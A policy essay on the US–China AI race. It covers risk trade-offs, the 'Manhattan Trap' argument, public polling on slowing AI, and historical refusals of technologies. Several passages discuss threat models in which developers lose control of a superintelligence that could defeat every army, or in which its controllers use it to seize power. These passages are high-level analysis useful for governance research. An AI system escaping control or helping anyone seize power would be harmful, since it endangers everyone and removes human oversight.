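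A single company can't easily use America's lead over China to slow down for safety, because its closest competitors are other American companies. If Anthropic paused for nine months, OpenAI would probably overtake it long before a Chinese developer did. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that fear their own models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Companies are free to do that, but they need some assurance that their American competitors will do the same. Congress could provide that assurance without an agreement with China, as long as the delay was shorter than the lead. So the claim that a lead gives a country time to work on safety is a good reason for regulation.

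### How much risk is worth taking to avoid losing

Suppose hurrying would cut a country's chance of losing the race by ten percentage points. Let the harm of an AI catastrophe be 100 and the harm of losing be L. The lower chance of losing reduces expected harm by L/10, while each extra percentage point of catastrophe risk raises it by 1. The country should therefore accept at most L/10 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk.

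If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, L is 100 and the country should accept up to ten extra points of risk. If losing is a tenth as bad, the country should accept at most one. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still differ tenfold in the risk they would take, because they disagree about how bad losing would be.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the high value placed on not falling behind to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

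For most people, the low value of L seems closer to the truth. Life under a foreign or authoritarian government can be terrible, but people survive it, and such governments eventually fall. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. That is a reason to raise L, but a permanent dictatorship would have to be extraordinarily cruel to be as bad as everyone's death.

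A country weighing its own interests also leaves out most of the people it endangers. One extra percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths worldwide. About 4% of those people would be American, and the rest would bear the risk whether or not they cared who won.

The country may not gain the ten points, either. If its rival speeds up in response and restores the original odds, both countries end up with more risk and no better chance of winning.

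Katzke and Futerman show how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on a rival. In their example, the United States is about to build it, with a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence instead. If the United States thinks losing to China is as bad as extinction, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

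Now suppose that China's system would also carry a 10% risk of loss of control, and that losing is only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. On the same scale, where a catastrophe counts as 100, the expected harm from building is 10. With a 20% chance that China builds anyway, the expected harm from holding back is 20% × (10% × 100 + 90% × 10), or 3.8, so the United States should hold back. It should build only if it is more than about 53% sure that China would otherwise build. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, that threshold would fall to 10%.

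### The Manhattan Trap

Losing the race would be almost as bad as extinction only if superintelligence left every other country helpless. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it defeats the case for racing. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries, and every government knew this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or missiles before the project was finished.

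The United States would avoid that danger if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. Secrecy might help, but the enormous data centres such a project needs would be hard to hide, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

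A country whose project escaped attack would still have to control the system it built, because a system that could defeat every other army could defeat that country's army too. Katzke and Futerman add that the rapid improvement needed for such a military advantage would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

Even winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. The few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. They could ignore courts and elections, or carry out a coup. Americans who wanted to save democracy from Beijing would have to trust whoever ran the project not to seize power.

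Supporters of racing can best defend their position by making a weaker claim about AI's power. AI might give a country better weapons, better intelligence and a richer economy without leaving anyone helpless. China would then have less reason to attack, and losing control of AI might be less disastrous. Katzke and Futerman largely accept this, and say that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But if a country could recover from losing the race, L is low, and avoiding that loss justifies only a small extra risk. Supporters of racing must assume the same level of AI power when they estimate the danger and the prize.

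The trap argument shows that a race would be dangerous, but not that staying out would be safer. A country that holds back could still be harmed if its rival continues and either wins or causes an accident. Katzke and Futerman treat the contest as an assurance game, so their case for restraint depends on whether the two countries can check on each other.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. They warn that a country entering the race could lose it, start a war, or lose control of the technology.

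A country that is ahead can easily overlook the possibility of losing. If American talk of racing led China to start a crash programme, the United States might face a stronger competitor than it does now, and China might win.

Rendall and colleagues are less worried than Katzke and Futerman about a deliberate attack. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over what looks like a computing project. An attack would be more likely if leaders could see an intelligence explosion under way.

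War could also start through misjudgement. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might believe it was stronger. Automated weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to automate part of that decision. Taiwan adds to the danger because China claims it and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

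Unlike past arms races, an AI race carries the risk of losing control of the technology. Racing draws effort away from safety and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States win the race and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China wouldn't attack before the United States won, that it would submit afterward without unacceptable harm, and that Washington would still care about safety.

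A country can defend racing by arguing that someone will win and that a careful winner is better than a careless one. Even if that is right, the careful country has a reason to help its rival avoid an accident. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing ways to align AI for the same reason. But some alignment techniques also make AI more useful, so sharing them could help the rival compete.

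### How talk of a race can start one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Such talk encourages people to see AI as a contest with one winner, crowds out discussion of how AI could benefit everyone, and may start the race it describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have money at stake, though Rendall and colleagues think some of those involved believe what they say.

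The United States has wrongly feared falling behind a rival before. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles, and built more of their own to catch up. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* reports that this "missile gap" was a myth and that the United States had been ahead. The extra missiles still brought risks of accident and escalation.

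Warnings about AI can also feed the rivalry between the United States and China. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but doesn't want it used as a pretext for entrenching American developers or escalating that rivalry.

People who favour racing can reply that the rivalry would exist whatever anyone called it. China's security minister can see without American speeches that a model able to break into power stations is a threat, and export controls do more than words to convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold it back. This is a fair point about competition in general, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because there is little evidence that China is racing to build it and American officials say openly that the winner takes all.

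Small changes in what each side expects could change whether a country should race. In the example where losing is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is a 40% chance that China would build superintelligence if the United States did not, and go ahead if it thinks the chance is 60%. If American talk of an inevitable race raised that chance from 40% to 60%, it would help cause the race it predicted.

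## What the public says it would accept

A government that takes extra risks to stay ahead of China does so on behalf of its citizens, and polls give some idea of whether they want that. At least five organisations polled Americans about AI in September and October 2026, around the time Amodei called for a slowdown. Large majorities favoured slower development and safety rules, fewer people wanted a halt, and respondents disagreed about whether to risk falling behind China.

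### Slowing, pausing and stopping

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. The pace of AI development was "too fast" for 64% of them, "about right" for 27% and "too slow" for 8% (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

People can think AI is moving too fast without fearing a catastrophe. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was self-driving trucks. Axios notes that Americans were growing unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. Some of the 64% would presumably want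 AI to slow down even if it were perfectly safe.

It is also hard to say whether the number has gone up. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, which looks like no change, but the figure is 75% if the 16% of respondents who weren't sure are excluded. Measuring a trend requires repeating the same question, as Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, did. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

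Support for a halt varies widely with the choices a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

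Public First, polling for Politico, gave 2,064 adults a different choice in an online survey from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. People who wanted AI to slow down without stopping had to pick the closer of these two answers or neither, which probably explains much of the gap between the 48% and Quinnipiac's 30%.

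Polls by campaign groups show even higher numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. According to its publication *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% agreed with the statement that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

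That last result suggests support for something close to nuclear reactor licensing, under which the operator has to prove safety first. But it may overstate how many voters want that for AI. More than four in five agreed, but people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one mentions no drawbacks. "Smarter-than-human AI" may also seem distant and easy to do without, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems". The 30% better indicates how many people prefer a halt when a slowdown is also an option.

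Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about rules. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. A majority that large would probably remain if the question were worded differently. But a legislator can learn little from it about how strict the standards should be, because the question covers both a rule that delays each model for a week and one that delays it for two years.

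### When the question mentions China

Slower development is easy to support if it seems to have no downside. Critics of regulation say it would let China take the lead, so a fair test of public support has to mention China.

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh caution against speed in AI development, but only some of their questions mention a rival. Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, mentioned slower development but no rival. A Fox News poll of registered voters, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), offered the option of rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead. Swartz (2026) reports the result without percentages in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means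 Falling Behind China)*. Goddard (2026) also gives no percentages when reporting the result of a further question in the Politico poll, in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

| Source | Possible cost of caution | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
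| Balara, December 2025 | Losing ground to countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | China takes the lead | A majority | A minority |
| Goddard, September 2026 | The United States falls behind | Split | Split |

Comparing Gallup with Fox News gives only weak evidence that a rival increases support for speed. That support was 9% in Gallup's poll and about 20% in the Fox News poll, with no drop in support for caution. But 11% of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while almost everybody in the Fox News poll picked a side. If Gallup's unsure respondents had all chosen speed, the two polls would match without any effect from China. The polls also differed in their samples, since one covered all adults and the other only registered voters. Gallup's cautious option was keeping safety rules, while Fox News offered a "careful approach", which even people who favor speed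 might say they want.

Americans are split on whether it's acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the danger, according to Politico's summary of its poll, which Goddard quotes. Change Research, however, found a majority for caution on what looks like much the same trade-off. One possible reason for the difference is that Change Research asked about "stricter rules", which voters like, while Politico asked about slowing down. Without the full percentages, it is hard to say how far apart the two results are.

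Asking the same people twice avoids some of these problems. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, did this in a survey from 2024 or earlier. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this a 14% increase from the first time it asked. If the group means percentage points, the share was 19% the first time.

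That effect is large, but it probably overestimates what a single mention of China would do, because respondents had just heard about the threat and could guess why they were being asked again. There was no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about the threat.

Still, suppose the threat from China moved 14 points from caution to speed in the autumn polls. Quinnipiac's 86% to 9% for safety standards would become 72% to 23%. Politico's 48% to 31% for a pause would become 34% to 45%, reversing the result. So talk of China could plausibly defeat a pause while leaving safety standards popular, which fits both Politico's split and Change Research's majority.

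A cleaner method is to give randomly chosen groups different arguments and compare their answers. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Americans read different arguments about an arms race with China. GovAI concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the choices people face in 2026.

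The questions in the table also leave out the option that matters most in an assurance game, slowing down if China does too. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% of respondents, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Some people who reject slowing down alone might accept an agreement with inspections, but a poll about slowing down alone doesn't measure how many.

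### Is leading important to people?

A poll that asks only about leadership in AI can make the public look determined to win. In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated it 6 or higher, and concludes that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

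Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults nearly the same question in June 2026 and found weaker support, with 43% calling leadership extremely or very important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). The two results hardly conflict, though opinion may have shifted. Another 34% told Pew that leading was "somewhat" important, and many of them would have chosen a 6 or a 7 on RAND's scale. RAND's "resounding yes" therefore includes a good deal of mild agreement.

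People can also call every goal important in ratings like these. When AP-NORC asked about several goals in the same poll, about eight in ten people rated human control highly, and slightly under half rated competing with China that highly. Swartz, writing about Change Research's polls, says voters hold both priorities and mostly choose safety when they have to pick. This seems right when the choice is about rules, but the Politico result makes it doubtful when the choice is about a slowdown.

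Many respondents may also be wrong about which country leads in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, only 12% thought the United States was, and 33% weren't sure. As the comparison of models and computing power showed, the United States is ahead. People who think China already leads wouldn't see slowing down as giving up an American lead, and they may take "falling behind" to mean falling further behind. Learning that the United States leads might make them less worried about competition, or it might make them want to protect that lead. GovAI recommended studying how accurate information of this kind affects opinion.

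### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats agree more about controlling AI than about how fast to develop it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, a gap that sampling error could easily produce. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored keeping safety rules even if development slowed.

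The partisan gap is wider on questions about pace. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 backed a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. In Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. Republicans put more weight on leadership, which 54% of them told Pew was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

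Trump's opposition to a slowdown is closer to his own voters' views than to the country's, and even his voters don't solidly support it. Swartz reports that more Republicans favor stricter AI rules than oppose them, even if China might take the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought neither his administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). But Democrats gain little from this. Labow reports that 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

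### How much risk would people tolerate?

A safety regulator would want to know the highest chance of catastrophe that people would accept. Polls mostly ask how worried they are.

In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Politico described this combined 63% as seeing "a real possibility" of it. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that summer, only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

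A person can consistently give all three answers, because a risk can be worrying without being likely. But the answers can't be converted into a probability, because one person might use "moderate" to mean 30% and another to mean one in a thousand. By HSE's standards, a 30% risk is unacceptable, while a risk of one in a thousand is open to discussion.

Axios argues that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is surely true, but passengers can take another flight, and the argument leaves out what people hope to gain from AI. No large poll of 2026 seems to have asked people for the largest risk they would accept, which Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter".

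The closest evidence comes from *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a study of people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. People said the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority.

The 30% figure doesn't measure how much risk people accept. A family might think a 5% chance of a house fire far too high and still spend more on food than on smoke alarms. The study also found that people wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing extinction. It does suggest that people who believe a danger is serious don't automatically put it ahead of other concerns. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in return for a far longer life, but this is still untested. A pollster could test it by randomly varying the odds, the benefits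 and whether a rival would go ahead anyway.

### Opinion outside the United States

Most of the people who would bear the risk live outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people, about 2,000 in each of seven countries. On average, people in all seven agreed strongly that "AI requires regulation". Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were more supportive.

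In an older survey of students in China, described by the Jamestown Foundation, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The foundation also says the students strongly believed the government should regulate AI, but only 31% said so, while 6% disagreed and the rest apparently had no firm view. Students are also a poor guide to Chinese public opinion as a whole.

People give up nothing by agreeing that AI requires regulation, and in China agreeing carries no risk because regulation is government policy. "Regulation" can also mean anything from fraud rules to limits on superintelligence. We would learn more about the chances of mutual restraint by asking Chinese citizens whether they would accept slower progress if America might pull further ahead. It would also help to ask Europeans, who have less of a lead to lose and might find the choice easier.

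### Does using AI amount to consent?

People tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but more of them are using it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, while the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Anyone who gives more weight to what people do than to what they say could conclude that the public has chosen to accept AI.

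People sometimes act against the worries they report to pollsters. In RAND's survey, 72% of Americans rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Just before the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

But a person's decision to download an AI app doesn't show whether they accept the risk AI poses to society. Suppose a billion people use AI, and each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe would fall by one percentage point if they all quit. At the value American regulators put on a life, that reduction would be worth about $100,000 to each user. If one person quits alone, the risk falls by perhaps a billionth as much, which is worth about a hundredth of a cent to that person. Someone who would vote for everyone to give up AI therefore has almost no reason to give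 it up alone. Users are in much the same position as the developers in the prisoner's dilemma.

People also use a different product from the one they fear. A chatbot that helps with a tax form already exists, and using it doesn't require its maker to build a superintelligence. Politico's question separated the two better than most, because the option to pause described today's AI as "good enough". The 48% who chose it could keep their chatbots and still want companies to stop there. Subscriptions help pay for the next model, but customers can't buy the current one on condition that their money isn't used that way.

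Many people use AI without being reassured by it, so use does not show approval. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, a higher share than among people who never used them. Gallup (2026) reports that young American adults have become more negative about AI despite adopting it. Neither finding shows that using AI makes people worry, since frequent users may differ in age or in what they read.

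A stronger version of the opposing view concerns priorities instead of purchases. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause extinction but didn't put it in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction probable. People who expected a foreign army to kill everyone would presumably put defence near the top of their list. On this view, many of the answers about extinction are closer to a mood than to a belief that people would act on, and a politician would be unwise to impose a costly slowdown because of them.

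This is a good reason to doubt that the public would give up much for caution, but it is weak evidence that the public has agreed to the danger, since people can leave an issue off their list of concerns because they see no way to affect it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, most people expected companies to develop superhuman AI even though most also wanted an immediate pause. Someone who wants a pause but doesn't expect one has little reason to give up a useful chatbot, and may not bother to rank AI above the cost of living in a poll.

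## When societies have refused a technology

Several countries have given up technologies that their competitors went on developing, and some have kept to that decision for half a century. So it is false that no society gives up a useful technology while its rivals pursue it, though people who want AI to slow down but don't expect it to may believe this. It is harder to rule out that societies refuse only what they can easily do without. If that is true, past refusals give little reason to hope that societies will refuse AI, which investors value in trillions of dollars.

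A good test case would be a technology that people were tempted to use but didn't. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. Few of the famous refusals fully meet that standard.

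### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the US government to building a supersonic airliner in June 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. The Soviet Union developed its own, the Tu-144. Supporters of the American plane argued much as supporters of an AI race do now. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, they promised as many as 50,000 jobs if the United States won, and warned that airlines would spend a fortune overseas if it lost.

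Congress stopped the supersonic transport anyway. By 1971 it was years behind Concorde and over budget, and environmental campaigners had made it one of their main targets because of its noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. On March 18 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding; six switched votes would have reversed the result. The Senate agreed six days later by 51 to 46. Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, called the vote "a severe blow" to the workers and to American leadership in aerospace. Boeing laid off 7,500 people immediately, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State. When the administration tried to revive the plane in May, the Senate refused by a wider margin, 58 to 37, as The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported.

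The rivals built their supersonic airliners anyway and did badly. The Tu-144 carried passengers only in 1977 and 1978. Concorde flew until 2003, but only the state-owned British and French airlines bought it, and American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* says their governments had to absorb billions of dollars in development costs. Boeing's 747, which held up to 452 passengers compared with Concorde's 100, came to dominate long-distance travel, although Senator Barry Goldwater had predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airframes.

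Congress gave up a plane that would probably have lost money, so this is a poor example of a society sacrificing something valuable. It is a better example of a legislature rejecting the argument that the country must not fall behind. Nobody in 1971 could be sure that Concorde would fail, and airlines still held options to buy dozens of them. According to American Heritage, the argument about falling behind might have won if the project had been further along, with more money and jobs at stake.

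The United States also restricted its rivals' planes. It has generally banned civil supersonic flight over its territory since 1973 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*). That ban may soon end. In June 2026, the FAA announced a proposed noise standard for new aircraft that can fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). The agency aims to finish the rules by mid-2027. If it meets that date and the aircraft work as promised, the ban will have lasted about 54 years and ended because engineers solved the problem that caused it.

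### Nuclear power in Austria, Italy and Germany

In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Voters rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the station has never run. Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978 and added the ban to the constitution in 1999. Austrians gave up the station's electricity but still bore part of the risk of nuclear power, because neighbouring countries kept their reactors, including some near the Austrian border.

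Italy ran four nuclear reactors before a 1987 referendum, held after the Chernobyl disaster, effectively ended its program. Voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Meanwhile, Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants. On September 23, 2026, the Senate gave final approval to a law preparing for new reactors. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the law doesn't authorize any construction, which is years away. In a June survey cited in the article, about 55% of Italians favoured new types of nuclear plant, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

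Nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity when the Fukushima accident led Angela Merkel's government to decide to close them by 2022. Eight reactors closed for good in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) quotes Chancellor Friedrich Merz as regretting the decision but ruling out a return. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that three months later, former managers of German plants told the government that engineers could restart the reactors. They relied on a report, prepared with a pro-nuclear group, which found that up to 14 could be restarted. If they are right, the obstacle to a return is mostly political.

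AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries that turned away from nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Most of those deaths would presumably come from air pollution, since countries without reactors burn more coal and gas. The refusals may therefore have been mistakes. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to Bloomberg's *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* (2026).

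Refusing a technology can also make the decision harder to reverse. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that regulation and public opposition interrupted this learning for nuclear power from about 1970, so reactors stayed expensive and countries had less reason to build them.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

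In 1998, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops, under pressure from consumers and environmental groups. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grew such crops on a large scale, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Approvals resumed the following year, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had delayed them unduly.

Losing the case barely changed what European farmers grow. Since 2015, each member state has been able to ban the growing of genetically modified crops in all or part of its territory, and more than half have done so. The only modified crop on sale to EU farmers is an insect-resistant maize, grown mainly in Spain. In the United States, modified varieties cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize and soybeans.

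European farmers gave up some yield and spent more on controlling insects. Shoppers lost very little, because ordinary crops were plentiful. The EU imports millions of tonnes of modified soybeans a year for animal feed, so its refusal covers growing modified crops but not using them. That compromise has lasted 28 years, though in 2023 the European Commission proposed looser rules for many gene-edited plants.

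### Human cloning and edited embryos

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many countries moved quickly to ban the cloning of human babies. The United States has no federal law against it. There is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a baby. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that biology isn't the only barrier to cloning humans.

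Editing an embryo's genes, which makes changes that the child can pass on to later generations, is easier to do. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls in China from edited embryos. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Authorities learned of the experiment only after the pregnancy had begun, so the rules were less effective at detecting it than at deterring other scientists.

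*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes human genetic modification as a striking case, because countries have barely pursued it even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. But a government that wanted cleverer workers would wait at least twenty years for the first of them, and nobody knows how to produce them reliably. Infertile couples can already use IVF, and people at risk of passing on a serious disease can usually have embryos screened instead of edited. The temptation may grow. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced nearly $30 million in funding for embryo-editing research.

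### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin or a tumour and escape. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

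The pause lasted seven months and had no legal force, yet nobody is known to have broken it. Scientists gave up little by complying, since they could carry on with other experiments and expected the pause to be short. A rival who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so few people stood to lose money. By 1978 the company Genentech was making human insulin with bacteria, and the American government relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe.

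This is closer to what many people now want for AI than any of the bans are. The scientists closest to the work asked for a pause, used it to agree on precautions, and then resumed the work. But they set the terms of the debate themselves and gave the wider public little say in whether the work should resume.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stockpile, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing or possessing such weapons, but it did not set up a system of inspections.

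The Soviet Union cheated from the start, expanding its program behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It employed tens of thousands of people to develop weapons from anthrax, smallpox and plague, and some of them used genetic techniques that Western scientists had briefly stopped using. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after scientists had defected and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

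This case suggests that a major power may break an agreement if it can do so in secret. But the United States didn't resume its own germ weapons program, even though it had long suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. The cheating didn't seem to give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its officials considered germ weapons unreliable in battle. They also didn't want to encourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford. The United States has now gone 57 years without resuming the program, including at least 17 in which its main rival was breaking the treaty.

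### The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because of this. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

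By then the project had cost close to $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Many of the scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work. A rivalry can start a project that then continues for other reasons, so proof that China wasn't racing to superintelligence might not stop an American company from building it.

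In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers tend to treat the episode as a cautionary tale, partly because rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Three years later, the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved work on it in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. The Soviet Union was already working on its own hydrogen bomb. This case fits the pessimistic claim best, because officials believed that the weapon might be decisive and that their rival would build it anyway, and they saw no adequate substitute.

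### What the lasting refusals had in common

The cases differ in how much a competitor could gain by going ahead, and in how easily others could tell.

| Technology | How long the refusal lasted | Gain from breaking ranks | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Who bore the risk | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | 55 years so far | Small; Concorde lost money | High | Boeing 747 | People under flight paths | Three programs |
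| Nuclear power | Austria 48 years; Italy 39; Germany 15 since the decision | Moderate | High | Fossil fuels, renewables, imports | Mostly people near plants | Dozens of countries |
| Modified crops in the EU | 28 years, with exceptions | Moderate, mainly for farmers | High; tests can identify them | Ordinary crops | Consumers and the environment | 15 countries at first, now 27 |
| Cloned or edited babies | Nearly 30 years, with one known breach | Small and slow | Moderate | IVF and embryo screening | The child and any descendants | Many laboratories and clinics |
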